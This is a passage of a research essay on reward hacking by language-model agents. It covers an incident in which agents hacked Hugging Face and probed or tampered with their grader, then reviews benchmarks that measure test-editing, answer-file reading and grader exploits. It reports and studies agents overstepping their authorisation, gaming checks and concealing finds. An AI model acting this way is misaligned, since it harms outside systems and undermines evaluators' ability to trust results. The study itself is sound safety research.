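The agents could have submitted these flags and stopped, but some had read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, and warned the others that the grader also checked how an agent had obtained its flag. One agent wrote, "PAPER SAYS FLAG CAPTURE NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". OpenAI's instructions supported this view. According to METR, OpenAI had told the agents to use only the given flaw and said that any other approach would fail.

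The agents expected the grader to search their transcripts for the first appearance of the flag. Agents that had calculated their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the grader to reject even a convincing attack that came later. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their own task.

The agents did not have a way to make the grader accept the flag. From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, most of the activity on the board was about this problem. Agents tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier versions, and looked for ways to interfere with the grader. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own runs, apparently to deceive the automated grader rather than people.

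The agents also ran experiments to learn about the grader. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it normally can't see what happens next. Some agents therefore arranged for information about the grading process to reach the board after they had submitted. One attempt revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader. An agent that ran such an experiment could fail its own task, so the board's organisers looked for volunteers that had little budget left or considered themselves poisoned. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, but others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded that the sacrifice was rational.

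The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist in OpenAI's version of the benchmark. OpenAI's grader did not examine how an agent had obtained its flag, so the calculated flag would have been enough. Most agents had the correct flag before they stopped attacking Hugging Face, in many cases days before. OpenAI says the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

The agents' mistake was understandable, since the paper, the public code and their instructions all suggested that the grader was stricter than it was. The more serious problem for the evaluation is that an agent could pass without hacking the program at all. METR did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so it is unclear how many passed this way.

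The missing check may also explain why two estimates of how many tasks are impossible differ. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of tasks can't be solved through the intended flaw, but OpenAI's models had failed only 22%. With OpenAI's grader, a model could pass such a task by exploiting another flaw.

### Did they want the answers or the grader's rules?

Early coverage described the attack as a theft of answers. Memorandum's newsletter article *When Reward Hacking Escaped The Lab* reported that the models "stole the answers to their own exam". In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner similarly wrote that the models concluded that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym solutions and broke in to steal them.

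These accounts appeared before the August reports, when Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Dubach (2026) notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the attackers reached five customer datasets that appeared related to benchmark material. This fits a search for answers and a search for clues about the grader equally well, since a log of the files an agent opened doesn't necessarily show what it hoped to learn from them.

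The benchmark probably had no complete answer key to steal, since its developers lacked exploits for some tasks. The closest substitute would have been records of another model's successful runs. The agent that started the board had found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with another model's runs on CyberGym, a related benchmark, and asked whether anyone had credentials. Such records might contain a useful solution and might also show how a grader judged it.

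The agents later downloaded private CyberGym files. CyberGym tests whether an agent can trigger a known flaw, and ExploitGym already provides an input that triggers the flaw. CyberGym's answers would therefore have solved only the first part of an ExploitGym task, though the agents may not have known what the files contained.

In August, OpenAI called attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It had much better evidence than the early commentators, including the agents' chains of thought, their messages and its own system logs. OpenAI's review also found that similar probing had increased during the research model's training. One agent got into a CyberGym application on another cloud service and looked for an earlier run that might have solved its task, but found nothing useful. Another wrote "Yet goal solution" after acknowledging that attacking Hugging Face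 was arguably unauthorised.

But OpenAI also reports that, in many cases, agents that already had the correct flag kept attacking Hugging Face because of their reasoning about the supposed grader. Its account therefore includes both motives, though it emphasizes looking up solutions more.

METR and Redwood Research ranked the grader first among the things the agents were looking for. They had access to the messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning. To study motives, they used an AI model to examine 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

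| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents were interested in the grader, and most were also interested in solutions or other runs. The analysing model labelled the grader as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other runs as the main motive for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that an agent may have wanted the records for something other than a solution.

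Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes METR and Redwood as saying that the main reason for the attack was to learn how the grader worked. She also writes that the agents weren't trying to uncover the exam's answers. The quotation matches METR and Redwood's report, but her claim about the answers goes too far, since 89 of the 100 agents showed some interest in solutions or earlier runs.

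The agents that led the attack also had different aims. The one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find earlier agents' logs for its exact task. The board's most prominent organiser hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack, which would let it replace those programs with easier ones. It thought this unlikely and lost interest when other agents found no connection.

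METR's reading is probably right for most of the agents in its sample, while OpenAI's early reading fits a substantial minority. The agents kept going after they could calculate every flag, so they can't have been looking only for flags. A working exploit would still have been valuable, because it would have passed both of the checks they expected. But many agents had concluded that no such exploit existed for their task, so learning how to fool the grader was a more promising plan than looking up a solution.

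Both aims count as searching for reward information, and the agents began before they knew whether Hugging Face had any. METR found that the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting to share with the board.

### How much the investigation could establish

The figures for motives are uncertain mainly because of how METR and Redwood obtained them. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They didn't see it lie, but they couldn't rule that out.

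They also had no time to inspect the motive classifications carefully. The 100 agents all joined within about an hour on 11 July, so they may not represent the agents that started the search or joined later. The classifications depend on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, the same kind of evidence that was behind the claim Anthropic had to withdraw.

The data on the board was more complete. The investigators identified the probable author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. Parts of many transcripts were missing, but the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

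OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

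OpenAI had wider access to the records, but it was investigating its own systems. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report did not include the prompt given to the agents. METR's description shows that the prompt limited them to one flaw. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't judge how clearly the prompt set other limits, or whether it gave the agents an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible.

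### The agents that saw a problem

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, by contrast, Claude Mythos 5 treated the outside systems as part of the exercise.

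METR and Redwood looked for this kind of awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can't say what share of the agents had it. They could measure participation better. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. The rest may have refused, been busy with something else, or run out of budget.

At least one agent saw that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away. A second agent had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided against doing either because of the ethical risks, but kept using other stolen credentials.

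Other agents could strengthen or weaken such limits. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Both were using systems that agents had already broken into. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

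No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it, but none of them looked for one. One agent found a private key exposed in some logs and called for urgent action to contain the leak, but it sent the warning to the message board.

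## What separates searching for reward information from finding a flaw by accident?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for information about their grader without knowing whether the site had any. Ten years earlier, a much simpler agent also earned a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, but it did so without looking for anything.

### The boat that drove in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course, though most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed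 into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

The racing agent discovered circling by trial and error. Such an agent begins with more or less random moves, and the training algorithm makes the moves that led to points more likely. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the behavior to the reward, because the points for targets made circling a better strategy than racing. The agent didn't need any representation of the scoring rule, since the algorithm worked from the points alone. Its random moves revealed which actions earned points, but it didn't make them in order to find out.

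A language-model agent asked to fix a function that reads dates might begin by searching the whole computer for files with "grader" or "expected" in their names, though nothing in the task has mentioned such a file. Unlike the boat, this agent seems to be acting on a general idea that tasks like this one have graders and that graders need answers.

Language-model agents can also find flaws by accident. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes agents that come across exploitable details, such as a metadata file, "through normal exploration while pursuing the task". An agent that opens a folder to get its input data and sees the answers there has found them by accident, whatever it does next. Moving the answers elsewhere prevents that accident, but an agent that searches for them may still find them.

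Nobody can directly observe why an agent runs a command. Five signs in its behaviour help distinguish a search for reward information from an accidental discovery, but each sign also appears in some cases where the agent isn't searching.

### Looking before any sign of a leak

If an agent starts looking before the task, the files or an error message has hinted at available answers, it can't be reacting to a chance find. One example is the agent that later started the main message board in the Hugging Face incident. According to METR, it reasoned while still working alone that OpenAI's package server "might host more repos and be exploitable/info leak". It hadn't yet found a leak there.

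But agents also look around for ordinary reasons before they see any sign of a leak. Many begin by listing the files they can reach, to see what they have to work with. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid answer files in a simulated file system next to puzzles such as Wordle and counted any reading of those files as a hack, though they acknowledge that an agent may open files out of curiosity. A search for the word "solution" is therefore better evidence that an agent was looking for answers than a general listing that happens to include a solution file.

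### Steps that would be pointless for honest work

One way to apply this mark is to imagine that the task has no grader, only a person who wants the job done. Reading the faulty function would still help that person. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 122 questions from a different benchmark while trying to identify its test, which would not help someone who only wanted the answer to a question. Some Hugging Face agents ran experiments in which they arranged for details of the grading to reach the message board after they had submitted their work, and those would not help the person either.

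Agents also take pointless steps out of confusion or habit. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions that GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 in about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had rewarded calculator use. The sum could not have given the model any information about a score. The boat's circling also didn't help it finish the race and wasn't a search for information.

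### Dependence on what the information is worth

An agent that looks for answers to raise its score should look less often when the answers can't raise it. An evaluator can test this with two versions of a task, each containing a folder labelled "answers". In one version, the label says the answers are for this task, and in the other, it says they are for last year's questions. An agent that opens the folder equally often in both versions is probably just browsing, while one that opens it only when the answers are for this task is searching for the answers.

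This mark comes closest to the definition of a search because it concerns the purpose of the steps. It is also the hardest to see in a single trajectory, which contains only one version of the task, so evaluators usually need an experiment such as resampling to check it. The Hugging Face incident came close to a natural experiment, since the agents turned from the flags to the grader once they believed the flags alone would not count.

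However, an agent can have a legitimate reason to want information just to score better. If a task says that the agent's report will be marked according to `rubric.md`, the designer expects the agent to read that file. The agent may open it only to improve its score, but it isn't searching, because it already knows where the information is and that using it is allowed.

### Another route after a block

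An agent with no interest in the answers has no reason to look for a second copy when it can't open the first. OpenAI reports that on 9 July 2026 an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the company's network controls blocked it. The agent then used flaws in the package server to get around those controls. Before it was blocked, it might have thought that nobody minded whether it went online, but that explanation is much less plausible afterwards.

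Finding a new route after being blocked is evidence of searching only if both happen in the same run. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) describes a repair to a SWE-bench Pro task that closed the route to the withheld test through Git but left a readable copy elsewhere in the sandbox. In one of seven new attempts, the agent read the protected material. This shows that the repair was incomplete, but the agent had no memory of the earlier run and may never have tried the Git route.

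Working around obstacles is also much of what people want from an agent. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site so that its "updated" time showed a particular value, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to give itself the same rights, and changed the time. OpenAI rightly treats this as out of bounds, but the agent was looking for a way to do the task, not for an answer key or a grader.

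### Silence about the find

An agent that finds an answer by accident can say so, and the evaluator can then discount the result. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez gave models coding problems with faulty graders and, in some conditions, a tool for reporting faults. When a model filed a report, it did not also hack in 98.7% of cases. Gomez counted hardcoding answers and changing test files as hacking, but not reading those files, so the result is only indirect evidence that disclosure separates accidental discovery from searching.

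An agent's silence about where it got an answer is weak evidence that it searched for it, because the silence comes after the answer is found. An agent can read the answer in an error message and use it without mentioning it, and several of the training environments that Zarov and colleagues examined made this possible. It may also say nothing because the task asks only for a short string. Nor does citing the source rule out a search. The agent that fetched the official patch for the xz bug cited the page openly, although it had started looking for the patch almost at once.

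### When would a search be worth it?

A small calculation with invented numbers helps explain when agents might search. It doesn't assume that agents reason this way.

Let *s* be the agent's chance of succeeding honestly, *p* its chance of finding the answer key if it looks, and *u* its chance of success once it has the key. Let *c* be the cost of looking, measured in lost chance of success. For example, a cost of 0.05 could mean that the search uses up time that would have been worth five percentage points. An agent that doesn't find the key goes back to honest work, so its prospects with a search are

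*pu* + (1 − *p*)*s* − *c*

Without a search they are *s*. The gain from searching is therefore

*p*(*u* − *s*) − *c*

Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of finding the key, the key guarantees success, and searching reduces its reward by 0.05. The last column of the table shows the probability of finding the key at which searching breaks even.

| Chance of honest success | Gain from searching | Break-even chance of finding the key |
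|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.03 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.05 | +0.14 | about 5% |
| 0 (impossible task) | +0.15 | 5% |

On these numbers, searching is worth the effort on hard tasks but not on easy ones. Some agents look before they have seen any leak because, as the last column shows, a vague hunch that a key is available is enough to justify searching on an impossible task, while an easy task would require a strong hint.

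The agent's beliefs matter as much as the facts. The Hugging Face agents wrongly believed that *u* was close to zero for a calculated flag, so they had a reason to keep looking for something better.

Roth and colleagues tested the prediction about difficulty with five models and three puzzles, each at five levels of difficulty. Most models hacked more as the puzzles got harder. They also hacked less when the hack itself was harder, as the formula predicts for a lower *p* or a higher *c*. The hacking rates count both reading the hidden answer and exploiting a planted bug in the game, so they don't measure searching alone.

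The Hugging Face incident shows an even stronger link. OpenAI's figures imply that a task no model had solved was roughly 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as any other. But some of this could be due to chance, since an agent stuck on a task for 30 hours has far longer to stumble on the board than one that solves its task in an hour and stops. If the chance of stumbling on it were 1% per hour, the stuck agent would have a 26% chance overall. This explanation works less well for Roth's Wordle games, because the harder versions allowed fewer guesses.

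The same pattern could come from a trained habit. If looking in the repository history earned reward on hard tasks in training, the model may have become more likely to look there whenever a task seems hard. The habit could continue where it has no use, as calculator use did in GPT-5.1's case. An agent that weighed the benefit would stop once it learned that there was no answer key to find, whereas an agent acting from habit might carry on.

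Roth found that threatening to replace models if they lost made little difference to most of them, and that Claude and Gemini hacked less when threatened. This fits badly with the idea that models calculate whether looking is worthwhile, because the threat should make winning worth more compared with the effort of looking. Perhaps the models didn't believe the threat, or took it as a sign that they were in a test.

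### The marks applied to five cases

The history lookup in the table is the pytest run, in which Claude 4 Sonnet found the fix with `git log --all`.

| Case | Looked before any sign of a leak | Steps pointless for honest work | Depended on worth to the score | Took another route after a block | Silent about the find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | No, it didn't look | Yes, if the aim is to finish | No information involved | No | Nothing to report |
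| o1-preview | No, it was looking for its target | Only the command that printed the flag | Not tested | Yes, after the repair failed | Not known |
| History lookup | Possibly | No | Not tested | No block | No, it mentioned the later fix |
| BrowseComp | Yes | Yes, once it looked for the benchmark | Not tested | Yes, it found a second copy of the file | Not known |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, no agent tried to alert a human |

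Which marks are present matters more than how many. o1-preview took another route after being blocked, but a fault in the exercise caused the block, and most of the model's steps were reasonable attempts to find or repair the target. In the BrowseComp case, according to The Decoder, the model went through known benchmarks before it had found any answers, which is hard to explain as ordinary research. The pytest run is weak evidence by itself, because maintainers look through a project's history for legitimate reasons.

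The column about worth to the score has gaps, which is a serious weakness. Without a version of the task in which the information is useless, even the BrowseComp case depends on how we interpret the agent's steps and stated reasons.

Published audits use other criteria, so their rates don't measure how often agents search for reward information. Luo and colleagues count a passing run as a violation if the record shows a concrete way of cheating, a knowing choice to use it, and a connection with the grade. In one violation they identified, the user had given away the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent made up a constant so that its calculation would produce a matching result. The agent did this deliberately, but it hadn't searched for anything. The audit also covered only runs that passed, so it missed every search that found nothing.

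*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repair tasks, counts probing for solution files even when it doesn't affect the result, but groups it with other questionable behaviour in one broad category. People also find it difficult to judge purpose. When two of Luo's co-authors separately sorted 39 passing runs into legitimate passes, deliberate hacks and other unearned passes, they agreed on 31. The same person was the harsher judge in all eight disagreements.

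### When a chance find starts a search

Many real cases involve both an accidental discovery and a deliberate search. In the jq task that Jain describes, the agent noticed by accident that the installed program no longer had the bug, then searched for the fix. It makes sense to judge the two steps separately, by marking the point of discovery in the trajectory and checking whether the agent then continued with the task or began looking for more.

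Roth and colleagues saw a similar change over time. They had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the hidden answer, but after hacking once, they almost always did it again. Roth and colleagues consider this repetition hard to explain by chance.

That is right about the later games, but it doesn't show how the first discovery happened. Once an agent knows where the file is, its chance of finding the key is close to 1 and looking takes almost no effort. The gain in the formula is then roughly *u* − *s*, which is positive even for an agent that would win 90% of its games honestly. An accidental discovery can therefore change an agent's behaviour for the rest of its run, on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

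A chance find can also lead to concealment. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Claude Mythos "accidentally" found the answer key to a test while exploring a badly configured machine. Anthropic translated the model's internal activity into words, and in that translation the model was considering how to hide what it had done. The blog presents this as proof that a model can knowingly break the rules. The evidence is suggestive but second-hand. Even if the translation is accurate, it concerns what the model did with the key, not whether it had been looking for one.

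A search can be deliberate even if the agent finds something by accident along the way. METR found that many agents were already looking for a way to cheat through the package server when they noticed traces of other agents there. They hadn't expected to find a message board, and several expressed great excitement.

### Good engineering, an invitation to hack, or unclear rules?

Programmers read tests all the time, and a good agent should read the ones in its own repository. The marks don't count against that kind of reading, since it would help even if nobody were grading. A case in Luo's audit is harder to judge. An agent assigned to write tests fetched the project's own version of the exact test file and asked for the "verbatim" source, and the details it received then appeared in its submission. The agent could have learned the project's style from neighbouring tests, but it asked for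 the finished work. It didn't come across the file by accident, though it may have considered copying an acceptable way to do the job.

OpenAI acknowledges that finding hidden shortcuts can be just what developers want, which makes the boundary between welcome and unwelcome shortcuts hard to draw in training. Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to separate bad surprises from good ones, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts in its match against Lee Sedol. The marks of a search help determine only whether an agent was after reward information, which AlphaGo didn't need for its move, and not whether a shortcut is welcome.

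A security exercise invites probing more directly. Astral Codex Ten lists this among the mitigating factors in the Hugging Face incident, and it does make early looking weaker evidence of a deliberate search. But such an exercise invites agents to probe the target, not the grader, and the Hugging Face agents were told to use only one flaw. Agents have also attacked systems during ordinary office work. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through the package server to get online. It was looking for the task's materials rather than the answers, but nobody had suggested hacking.

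The remaining objection is that designers are to blame if they leave the rules unclear. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming in general to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. This explanation is convincing for the boat, and it also has good experimental support for language models. Gomez ran eight models on nine problems with faulty graders, with 360 runs in each condition.

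| What the model had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Task only | 23.6% |
| One added line in the prompt | 16.9% |
| A reporting tool | 15.0% |
| A written policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

Clear rules and a way to report the fault removed more than three-quarters of the hacking. The models hardly ever hacked on comparison problems with correct graders. In a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, switching to ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

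The designer may be responsible for leaving an opening, but whether an agent looks for it also depends on the model. Unclear rules don't explain why models behave so differently under the same rules. Gomez tried six other models that hacked in less than 8% of runs when given only the task, and left them out of the main experiment for that reason. In Roth's tests with hidden answer files, Grok 4.1 Fast hacked in 56.3% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in none. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacking, the rates fell for all five models they tested but didn't reach zero overall.

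## Which experiments show that an agent is searching?

Audits of ordinary runs can show when an agent starts to hack, but they rarely show whether it was looking for a way to do so. In *BenchShield* (2026), 314 of 456 trajectories contain reward hacking, which mostly began after the agent had done some legitimate work. The annotators recorded the first visible condition that the agent later exploited, but deliberately drew no conclusion about its motives. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models on 38 research tasks each and counted 105 hacks that the instructions had not asked for. In the runs checked for timing, hacking often became visible while the agent was exploring the task and its scoring. An agent may explore the scoring to find a weakness or just to learn what the task requires, and the record can look the same in both cases.

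An experiment can give better evidence that an agent is searching by changing one condition, such as how hard it is to do the task honestly or where the answer is stored, and comparing what the agent does in each case.

### What o3 did after failing to read its opponent's code

*Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, by Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, tests o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on games that the models are very unlikely to win. In one, the model plays tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against a perfect opponent. It has a command line, reads the game's code, loses a practice game and then plays one official game. A win earns 10 points, and a draw or a loss loses 1. The model can buy hints that reveal the best move. It can also cheat, for example by editing the file that stores the board or by running the hint program without paying.

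The opponent's code was compiled into a form that o3 could not read, but o3 often tried anyway and got only an error message. To test whether these attempts affected the outcome, Kroiz and colleagues took four o3 runs, two that ended in a hack and two in which o3 bought a hint. They re-ran the model 20 times from just before each action and 20 times from just after it. If the outcomes differ, the action or the reasoning that came with it caused the difference.

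The failed attempt to read the code had the largest effect in the runs that ended in a hack, and made hacking more likely. In the runs that ended in a hint, the largest shift came when o3 skipped the inspection and started the practice game.

o3 learned nothing about the game from its failed attempt to open the file, so a chance find can't explain the rise in hacking. Earlier differences between the runs can't explain it either, because both sets of re-runs shared the same history. But it is unclear whether the failure itself mattered. In one of the hacking runs, o3 had just reasoned that it would rather avoid hints to maximise its score, and that it might be able to copy the opponent's method. So it might have hacked even if the file had opened, a case that Kroiz and colleagues did not test.

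GPT-5 showed no such effect. Its attempts to read the code were unrelated to whether it hacked, and resampling three of its runs showed no clear pattern. In one run, the most influential step was using the hint program without paying, but GPT-5 didn't do this again in any of 20 re-runs. A rare accident can therefore look like a cause when only one run is examined. Anthropic's resampling of its own incidents went further by also changing what the model had read.

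### Does the price of honesty matter?

Kroiz and colleagues also varied the number of points deducted for a hint, with 20 runs at each setting. With a 7-point deduction, a win with one hint is worth 3 points, while a win by cheating is worth 10. With an 11-point deduction, even a win with a hint scores −1, the same as a loss. As the deduction rose, hacks became more common relative to hints for all three models, and at 11 points they almost never used a hint. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS, often used one even then. Gemini 3 Pro had the strongest tendency to hack and GPT-5 the weakest.

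This is evidence against the idea that a model cheats whenever it notices a loophole, because the price changes neither the loophole nor what the model knows about it. However, the measure alone can't show that hacking increased. It divides the number of runs with a hint by the number with either a hint or a hack, and ignores runs with neither. Suppose 10 of 20 runs end in a hint and 5 in a hack, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If a higher price leads the model to play honestly without a hint in 5 of those 10 hint runs, the ratio falls to 0.5, even though the number of hacks is still 5.

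The price test also mainly measures whether models use a flaw, not whether they search for one, because the instructions told them to study the game's code. Its most useful lesson for other experiments may be that testing how an agent behaves when stuck probably requires a task that it actually struggles with. Both o3 and GPT-5 hacked more after losing the practice game than after winning it, but merely telling o3 that it had lost made hardly any difference.

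### Hidden answers that nobody mentioned

Roth and colleagues came closer to testing searching directly by hiding answer files beside their puzzles. Software records every file the agent opens, so no judge has to interpret the run. In the main comparison, each model played 55 short series, five for each of 11 games with a hidden answer file. The prompt mentioned the file system but not the answer file. Separately, the models played five games whose code contained a planted bug.

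| Model | Opened the hidden answer | Exploited the planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% |

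A rate of 1.8% is a single series out of 55, so small differences mean little. The contrast between the columns is more informative, since GPT-5.4 never opened an answer file but exploited a bug in 28% of its series. An agent can come across a bug while reading the code to learn the rules, so a model's overall hacking rate is a poor guide to how often it searches.

Another of Roth's tests separates the two more clearly. Five models played Wordle, a word-guessing game, 30 times at each of six levels of concealment. At the easiest level, the prompt told the model where the answer file was. At the next, the file was in the model's home folder, but the model had to list the folder to find it. At the harder levels, the file was deeper among decoys, and at the hardest it was also encrypted, with the key in a different folder.

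At the easiest level, where they had the file's location, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it in every run. They never opened it at the other levels. In this game, they would use a leaked answer but didn't search for one. An evaluator who tested only the easiest level would have ranked them among the models that opened the file most often. The other three models opened the file less often as it became harder to reach.

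That decline doesn't rule out curiosity, since a model that was only browsing would also open fewer deeply buried files. Some of the models' reasoning is harder to explain as curiosity. After reading the rules of Wordle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided to check the file system "for any hints about the secret word". Gemini 3.1 Pro considered reusing a file that it had decrypted in an earlier game. In a version with only two guesses, a model discovered from the code that the game fills in short guesses with letters of the secret word. It could have won by using that flaw, but it went on to look for the answer and found it in a file. These are selected examples, so they show that such searches happen but not how often.

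A control in which the hidden file held the answer to a different game would help separate browsing from searching.

### Shortcuts in realistic work

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses tasks that are closer than Wordle to the work companies give agents, such as cleaning data, investigating computer logs and speeding up a program. Fixed rules classify the agent's commands and file accesses, again without a judge. The researcher checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, in which the agent had listed a folder without using its contents.

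In one log task, the agent must find particular identifiers in a 50-megabyte file, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. o3 listed the task folder, noticed an index that the grader used, and copied the identifiers from it in two commands. The rules reliably detect that o3 took the shortcut, but they don't show whether it was searching for one when it listed the folder.

In the benchmark, each of 13 models did 40 multi-step tasks and 35 longer chains of tasks. The benchmark also has harder versions, with more data and tighter limits but very similar shortcuts.

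| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
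| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 exploit rates rose on the harder tasks. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* attributes this to honest work becoming more complex than the shortcut, but an agent that works for longer also has more chances to find a shortcut by accident. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, an increase of about 90%, while o3's exploit rate rose by about two-thirds. Longer runs could explain all of o3's increase. They explain the increases in models with low rates less well, since GPT-4o's rate more than quadrupled, but those rates are based on very few incidents. The hard tasks also contained more decoy files, so the opportunities to exploit weren't quite the same.

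Among models that reveal their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, in which the agent often treated the shortcut as normal problem-solving. In those cases, the agent probably didn't trigger the detector by accident. But the 72% covers every kind of exploit, and only 24% of exploits were leaks, in which an agent takes an answer from information near the task. An agent that explains why it used a shortcut also may not have been looking for one. The benchmark's paper calls its sample rationales verbatim in one place, but its appendix describes them as synthetic reconstructions, so they aren't evidence of what any model wrote.

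### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Another way to avoid arguments about what counts as a hack is to make honest success impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the task description. They changed a single expected answer in one version and added a test that contradicted an existing one in another. They told the models to follow the description, so any pass had to come from a shortcut. For the 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, they also checked that the altered tests rejected both the original human fix and an empty patch.

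GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory tasks and o3 passed 49%. The models edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, or created objects that counted as equal to anything the test compared them with. Some programs counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second call.

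This design rules out almost all honest success, but it doesn't measure searching, because the models had the tests from the start. Zhong and colleagues then made the tests read-only, which stopped models from passing by editing them but not from writing special cases. Hiding the tests cut passes almost to zero, and most of the few that remained seem to have come from code written to cope with unexpected tests.

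Zhong and colleagues counted passes, not attempts, so their result doesn't show whether the models looked for the hidden tests. A model that searched the whole sandbox and found nothing would look the same as one that never searched. The result does show that nearly all the cheating had depended on seeing the tests.

*ImpossibleBench* also found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. This need not contradict the finding that agents hack more on harder tasks. None of these impossible tasks could be solved honestly, so difficulty could only affect how much work it took to cheat, and even a model that cheats has to put effort into understanding a complicated codebase.

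When the models could stop and ask for human intervention, cheating on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but changed much less for Opus 4.1. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore depended on having no accepted way to stop.

### Blocked agents search even when nobody is scoring them

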